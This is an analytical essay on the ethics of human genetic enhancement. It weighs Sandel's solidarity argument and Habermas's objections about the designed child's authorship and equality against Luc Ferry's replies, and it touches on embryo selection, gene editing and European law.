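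Sandel uses insurance to explain the loss of solidarity. In an example with invented numbers, 100 people buy health insurance, and 10 of them will each need treatment costing €10,000. While nobody knows who will fall ill, everyone has a reason to pay €1,000, an equal share of the €100,000 total. If a perfect genetic test then identifies the 10, the 90 healthy people leave, and each of the remaining 10 must pay the full €10,000 for their own treatment. Even if an imperfect test cleared only 50 people and they left, the other 50 would have to pay €2,000 each, twice as much as before.

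In this example the pool collapses because of what people know, and nobody has been enhanced. A state could also prevent the collapse by making insurance compulsory. But the 90 healthy people would have to support that law, and Sandel's deeper concern is whether they would. He thinks the best reason for the successful to help others is that their talents are good luck. If they came to see those talents as achievements, they would feel entitled to everything they earned and would regard the poor as "unfit" and in need of "eugenic repair".

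This argument has a gap, because a child whose parents chose its genes did not earn its talents either, and has as much reason as anyone to put its success down to luck. Sandel could answer that people who inherit money have not earned it but often feel entitled to it anyway. That may be true, but then the loss of solidarity is a psychological prediction, and his essay offers little evidence for it. *Normal Human Variation* adds that our present levels of solidarity and openness depend partly on accidents of biology, and that biomedical enhancement might raise them.

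### Ferry's reply in 2016

Ferry describes the three losses at length but refutes almost none of Sandel's argument. On responsibility, he imagines children born deaf or blind who reproach their parents for not using the available genetic tests and treatments. He understands why Sandel would find the reproach unjust, and says that others will find it quite legitimate, but he doesn't settle the disagreement. He also uses the wrong example, because Sandel does not ask parents to accept illness out of humility. A child who complained of having merely average intelligence would test Sandel's view better.

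Ferry also attributes to Sandel the fear that only the rich will be able to afford genetic engineering. Ferry supports this concern with a warning from Nick Bostrom, who defends enhancement but foresees a privileged group of ageless, healthy and beautiful geniuses. They would have little in common with everyone else except their past, and hardly anyone could move from the lower group to the upper. Bostrom therefore wants political measures to reduce the inequality, and Ferry grants that the problem deserves serious thought.

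For Sandel, the fundamental question is whether we should aspire to enhancement at all. Unequal access concerns him less, and he says that subsidies could make access to treatments such as growth hormone fairer. *Enhancing the collectivist critique* observes that he nevertheless assumes a free market in which parents choose without adequate regulation. Some of the harm he expects may therefore come from the market rather than enhancement.

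Ferry ends by predicting that the temptation to escape illness, old age and death will probably overcome all resistance, legitimate or not. He may be right, but the prediction doesn't answer Sandel, who himself calls the vision of a freedom without natural limits "appealing, even intoxicating". The drive to mastery may be harmful even if nobody can resist it.

### The genetic lottery

Ferry's 2023 argument for correcting the genetic lottery is a much stronger reply, though he did not direct it at Sandel. He calls the lottery blind, amoral and unjust, since parents whose child has a genetic disease did nothing to cause it. He accepts that one might call correcting it eugenics, but says it is the exact opposite of the murderous kind, because it would repair the injustices that nature inflicts on the weak instead of eliminating the weak. This contrast fits gene repair better than embryo selection,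 in which parents keep some embryos and discard others.

Sandel had already discussed an earlier version of this argument. He quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who wrote in the late 1960s that a new, voluntary eugenics would raise all the "unfit" to the highest genetic level. Sinsheimer counted the 50 million "normal" Americans with an IQ below 90 among the lottery's losers. Sandel agrees with Ferry about curing disease, so the lottery argument counts against him only if it extends to healthy people like these. Society would then have to decide which healthy people were the losers, and Sandel fears the attitude behind such a decision.

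Yet both philosophers start from the premise that nobody deserves their genes. Sandel infers that talented people should share what they earn from their talents, and Ferry infers that we should correct the results of the genetic lottery. A society could do both. If a public health service offered every child the same improvement and the fortunate paid most of the cost, that would be an act of solidarity. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that enhancement would also leave fewer people in need of help. Hauskeller objects that solidarity is part of a good life, not just a remedy for misfortune. Even so, it would be hard to justify leaving people disadvantaged so that others could have the satisfaction of helping them.

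Correction can strengthen or weaken solidarity, depending on who controls it. Suppose, in the invented example, that a genetic treatment before birth could prevent all 10 illnesses, and the parents of 8 of the children accept it. Only 2 people fall ill, and the cost of insurance drops from €1,000 to €200 per person. But the other 98 may ask why they should pay for an illness that two families could have prevented. If the treatment had failed for those two, nobody would have grounds to complain. Ferry praises both equality and individual choice, but here leaving the treatment to individual choice gives people an excuse to stop helping the sick.

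The example is also a problem for Sandel, because the treatment prevents disease and he does not object to it. Like enhancement, therapy can increase parents' responsibility and weaken sympathy for the sick. If these effects were sufficient reason to reject enhancement, they would also be reason to reject some therapies.

Ferry also argued in 2023 that moving from chance to choice extends autonomy, as marriage for love did. This argument works well for an adult who accepts a stronger heart. Sandel can warn that person that they are losing something valuable, but the decision concerns their own life. The argument works badly for a child's genes, because parents who select a child's traits are deciding for someone else, as parents did when they arranged marriages, whereas people who marry for love choose for themselves.

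## Habermas: the freedom of the genetically modified child

Habermas objects to enhancement on behalf of the child whose parents have chosen its genes. He died in March 2026, aged 96. Pensky (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas*, considers his career almost without parallel in modern history. His book on genetics appeared in German in 2001, and the English edition, *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), includes a postscript answering his critics.

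Habermas thinks that in a society of many faiths and outlooks, philosophers can no longer tell citizens which way of life is best, so he needs an objection that people with different values could accept. He does not treat nature as sacred. If adults could alter their own genes, he would see little difference from cosmetic surgery. He is troubled that parents would make an irrevocable change to someone else, guided by preferences that person may not share.

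### Authorship and equality

Habermas imagines a teenager who learns that her parents gave her a genetic disposition for mathematics, when she wants to be a musician or an athlete. If she had welcomed the gift, he would see little harm in it, and he compares that case to a vocation that runs in a family. But she rejects it, which puts her at odds with an intention her parents built into her body. Following the Danish philosopher Kierkegaard, Habermas believes that we become ourselves by looking back over our lives and taking responsibility for them. This girl may feel that her parents are co-authors of her life.

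Habermas argues that designed genes differ from natural ones, although the child chooses neither, because only designed genes reflect another person's intentions. He borrows Hannah Arendt's concept of natality, the idea that every birth is a new beginning and that this is why people feel able to begin things themselves. On his account, to distinguish what they are from what their upbringing has made of them, people need to refer to something that came before their upbringing and that no other person controlled. Their bodies serve this purpose unless their parents designed them.

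His other concern is equality. Children depend on their parents, but the dependence ends when they grow up. A designed child could never change places with the designer, and Habermas thinks modern law and morality assume that no one's dependence on another person is permanent. He fears that designed children would think less of themselves and find it hard to see themselves as free and equal members of the community. He doesn't expect other people to discriminate against them, and he doesn't accuse the parents of violating anyone's rights.

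Habermas presents all this as a risk. He admits that people might get used to having been designed and say "so what?".

### Presumed consent

Habermas allows genetic intervention in an embryo if the doctor can reasonably presume that the future person would agree to it. He thinks doctors can presume this only when preventing extreme evils such as a grave hereditary disease, because people who disagree about what makes a life good still agree about what is worst. A doctor who prevents such a disease treats the embryo as someone who will one day be able to agree or refuse, while parents who select a talent for their child consider only their own wishes. In a December 2002 interview with the French magazine *L'Express*, which Ferry quotes at length, Habermas said that a democratic legislature should list the permitted interventions and define each one precisely.

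This limit doesn't coincide with the usual line between therapy and enhancement. It is narrower because it excludes treating minor conditions, since Habermas says parents cannot know whether even a mild physical handicap might prove an advantage to their child. Yet in one passage he says that strengthening the immune system and prolonging life are consistent with clinical goals, although they go beyond preventing a particular disease. He doesn't explain how such goals would pass the strict test of consent.

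The interviewer from *L'Express* asked why genetic choices are worse than the many choices parents make in raising a child. Habermas answered that upbringing takes place through communication. Parents have reasons for what they demand, and an adolescent can challenge those reasons and break away. A genetic programme, he said, is a "mute" fact that the child cannot argue with.

### Language, schooling and talent

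Ferry makes four replies, the first of which disputes this contrast. Parents choose their children's schools and give them a mother tongue, a view of the world and moral principles, and much of this is irreversible. He sees no reason to think these influences are weaker than genes or easier to dispute. Children could argue with their parents about a genetic choice just as they argue about the choice of a school.

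Children could also argue with their parents about their genetic design, but winning the argument would not change their genes. A son who decides that his parents were wrong to teach him contempt for foreigners, by contrast, can give up the contempt. Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, reports Nick Bostrom's suggestion that future technology may allow people to reverse their parents' designs. Pugh adds that a child might have to live with an unwanted trait for years before being old enough to consent to the reversal.

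Ferry's example of language is harder for Habermas to deal with, because nobody loses a mother tongue by criticizing it. Habermas could say that a language commits a child to no particular life and that the child needs it to answer back. This is a good defence of teaching a child to speak, but it would also excuse a genetic change that left the child's future equally open.

In the postscript, Habermas considers parents who drill a small child in tennis or music before the child can accept or refuse. He concedes that such training may be as irreversible as a genetic change, and concludes that it is open to the same criticism. Ferry's comparison alone therefore cannot justify genetic design, since one could equally use it to condemn the training. But the concession also weakens Habermas's contrast between upbringing and genes. The important question now seems to be whether a choice pushes a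 child towards one kind of life or leaves many open.

Ferry adds that nobody could programme a gift for mathematics rather than the piano, because between 8,000 and 11,000 genes take part in even our simplest cognitive activities. That is roughly half of our 20,000 or so protein-coding genes. The figure is plausible as a rough count of the genes at work in brain cells, but it isn't a count of the genes that make one person better at mathematics than another. Geneticists have linked thousands of DNA variants to differences in intelligence and schooling, nearly all with tiny effects. This supports Ferry's claim that no single change would produce a mathematician, but it doesn't show that parents could never influence such traits. Farmers bred cows for higher milk yields long before anyone could identify the genes involved.

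Habermas says explicitly that he does not assume genes determine a person's life. He cares about the parents' intention and the child's knowledge of it, although he assumes that the technique works. Ferry accepts the mathematics example for the sake of argument, but points out that transhumanists want general improvements, such as more intelligence or strength. This objection is better than the one about the number of genes, because a child can use general abilities in almost any career.

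Habermas answers that even a better memory or greater intelligence may be unwelcome. People with excellent memories may be unable to forget things they want to forget, and very intelligent people may attract envy. Pugh thinks it is too demanding to require certainty that the child will benefit. Parents who read bedtime stories cannot be certain that the stories will do their child good, but they have good reason to expect it, and the same may be true of a better memory. Pugh grants that if the rare failures were terrible enough, even a small risk of them might be too much. Habermas would need to show that having an unwanted good memory is that bad, and his examples fall well short of showing this.

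### Choosing not to choose

Even if genes are harder to change or dispute than an upbringing, Ferry replies that once parents can intervene, doing nothing is also a decision. Children could blame their parents as easily for failing to improve them as for improving them. Ferry imagines Allen Buchanan asking Habermas why chance should be preferable to choice.

Habermas had already accepted the premise in his postscript, where he writes that once people have power over a child's genes, every person can regard their own genome as the result of somebody's action or omission. Ferry concludes that parents who intervene do nothing special, while Habermas concludes that the technology would burden all parents with a responsibility that nobody should have. For example, he foresees that parents who refuse a permitted treatment on principle may face accusations of neglect and the resentment of their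 own child.

The two complaints are still different. A daughter whose parents did nothing can say that they failed to help her, but not that they designed her to suit themselves. Habermas finds support for this distinction in *From Chance to Choice*, which Buchanan wrote with three colleagues. They admit that most of us might feel differently about the results of a natural lottery than about values our parents had imposed on us. Ferry mentions the book when he presents his question as Buchanan's, but he doesn't mention this partial answer to it.

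Ferry's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks parents can escape responsibility by leaving everything to nature. If a safe treatment could spare a child a painful disease, the child would have good reason to resent parents who withheld it, and Habermas would agree. The complaint weakens as the benefit becomes smaller or more a matter of taste. For example, few people would sympathize with a man who blamed his parents for not making him musical.

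If the law forbade parents to choose such traits, they would have no decision to answer for. This makes a general ban easier for Habermas to defend than leaving the choice to each family's conscience. Legislators would still have to justify denying children a benefit, but they would not have designed any particular child.

### The two short men

Ferry then argues that illness is not morally different from other kinds of suffering, and refers back to the two men who are 1.45 metres tall, only one of whom owes his height to a disease. He extends the argument to ageing. In his view, hardly anyone wants to grow old and die, so the consensus against old age is about as wide as the one against disease, and Habermas has no reason to accept one and ignore the other.

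The example of the two men works against a doctor who cares only about the diagnosis. But both men are adults who can ask for help themselves, and nothing in Habermas's argument prevents a doctor from helping both. If someone wanted to alter an embryo that was going to be very short, Habermas would ask whether the future person would certainly agree, and the cause of the shortness would not affect the answer. Given what he says about mild handicaps, he would probably oppose the alteration. Ferry can fairly object that this is too strict, but Habermas is not treating equal suffering unequally.

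Ageing is a stronger example, because it eventually harms everyone who lives long enough. Ferry overlooks the passage in which Habermas calls prolonging life consistent with clinical goals, so the two may disagree less than Ferry supposes. Ferry also overstates the consensus. Almost everyone wants to avoid dementia and frailty, but people disagree about whether living to 150 would be better than living to 85, and some, like Hauskeller, think we should eventually make room for others. A treatment that prevented the diseases of old age would pass a test of presumed consent more easily than one designed to extend life indefinitely.

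Pugh raises a more serious difficulty about therapy. If people must know that their genes came about by chance to see themselves as free, then a child cured of a hereditary disease before birth has also lost something essential, since the doctor replaced chance with a decision. Habermas could reply that a cure imposes no one's personal values on the child. But health is itself a value, and people disagree about what it includes; some deaf parents, for instance, do not regard deafness as an affliction. Habermas can meet this difficulty only by admitting that a child can become the author of its own life without a wholly natural genome. He would then be relying on presumed consent, and the argument from natality would support his case much less.

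### Situation and determination

Ferry considers his last reply sufficient by itself. He says that he and Habermas both belong to the philosophies of freedom, but that Habermas confuses a situation with a determination, a distinction Ferry takes from Sartre. A situation is the set of circumstances in which a person chooses, while a determination would remove the choice. Being born a woman does not oblige anyone to spend her life in the kitchen, and Marx and Engels were bourgeois who became revolutionaries. Ferry says he is no less free for being unable to leap like a tiger, and that a person exercises freedom even in prison. In his view, genes are part of our situation, whether or not our parents chose them.

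Habermas does not believe that genetic design destroys free will, though this reply would be a good answer to someone who did. He says that a designed person's freedom to lead a life of her own does not initially differ from anyone else's, since all of us live with genes we did not choose. He asks whether she can still see herself as the sole author of her life and as her parents' equal. Pugh notes that the philosopher Matti Häyry finds two vocabularies in Habermas, one of freedom and one of dignity. Ferry's reply deals only with freedom.

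A follower of Sartre could answer that a girl who feels bound by her parents' design is deceiving herself, because she can always refuse to study mathematics. Telling her so might help. But as Pugh explains Habermas's view, she would carry in her own body what she wanted to rebel against, and this would strengthen her feeling of being trapped even if the feeling were mistaken. Parents who could foresee this would have a reason not to modify her genes.

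Ferry's reply also has implications he would presumably reject. If prisoners are free in the sense that matters, then jailers don't violate their freedom, and neither would parents who chose a docile child because docile children are easier to manage. Ferry could say that the jailer wrongs a prisoner by taking away his outward freedom to go where he likes, even though the prisoner keeps the inner freedom to choose an attitude. This distinction is sensible, but it means that an action can leave free will intact and still violate someone's freedom. Ferry would then have to ask which genetic choices do this, which is close to Habermas's question.

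None of this shows that Habermas is right. His claim about self-understanding is partly a prediction about how designed children would feel, and he has no evidence for it. Bernard Prusak, an American philosopher whom Pugh cites as a defender of Habermas, thinks that people may need their genes to be a matter of chance to regard themselves as autonomous, and that liberal critics have yet to answer this fully. Pugh replies that a child's surroundings shape it even before birth, through the mother's diet or the music she plays to it, and that nobody thinks this prevents the child from leading its own life. He suggests that we become our own persons later, when we learn to examine our values. If so, a designed child could also become its own person.

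Habermas's claim about equality does not depend on how the child feels, but he confuses a permanent effect with permanent authority. A daughter may never be able to undo the better memory her parents gave her, yet once she is an adult they have no more right to command her than other parents have. Habermas is right that she cannot design her parents in return. But children cannot choose their parents' mother tongue either, and this one-sidedness does not make them their parents' inferiors. Equality is in greater danger when parents choose a specific talent and then expect the child to use it, because they are trying to govern the adult as well as benefit the child.

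### Selecting and editing embryos

Companies now sell some of what Habermas feared. The American company Nucleus Genomics offers parents "genetic optimization" of their embryos, according to IEB's *Human Being*, a news page of the European Institute of Bioethics. The institute is critical of such services and called Habermas a prophetic voice in a tribute, IEB's *Jürgen Habermas*. Companies that test for complex traits add up the small effects of many DNA variants and rank a couple's embryos by the total. Parents can choose only among the embryos they have, so the likely gain in a trait such as intelligence is modest, and nobody can promise it for a particular child.

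Germline modification could in principle go further. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. He targeted a single gene, a far smaller task than changing the thousands of variants that affect intelligence.

The European Union's charter of rights, which Habermas cites, prohibits eugenic practices, especially those that aim to select persons. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty that France has ratified, forbids genetic changes intended to pass to descendants, even to prevent disease. Ferry and Habermas, by contrast, would both allow such changes against grave illness. In the United States parents have much more freedom to select embryos, but Congress has repeatedly barred the drug regulator from considering trials of embryos with heritable modifications.

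Habermas's main argument applies better to gene editing than to embryo selection. A girl whose parents edited her genes can say that she would otherwise have been different, but a girl whose parents selected her embryo would not exist if they had chosen another. Habermas discusses a similar problem in the postscript. He accepts that people cannot coherently object to a choice that settled who they are, but says that others may still criticize it.

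Habermas separately objects to testing embryos because the parents make a child's existence depend on its quality. Ferry disagrees, arguing that it is irresponsible to bring a child into the world to suffer and die young if one can avoid it. Ferry also says Habermas borrows the Church's argument that the embryo is a potential person. This is misleading, because Habermas finds the case for full human rights from conception inconclusive and accepts that other rights can outweigh the embryo's protection. Ferry is more convincing about grave disease, since Habermas himself presumes that nobody would want to be born with it. But Ferry's reason applies only to embryos that face serious suffering, so it does not justify ranking healthy embryos by their expected intelligence.
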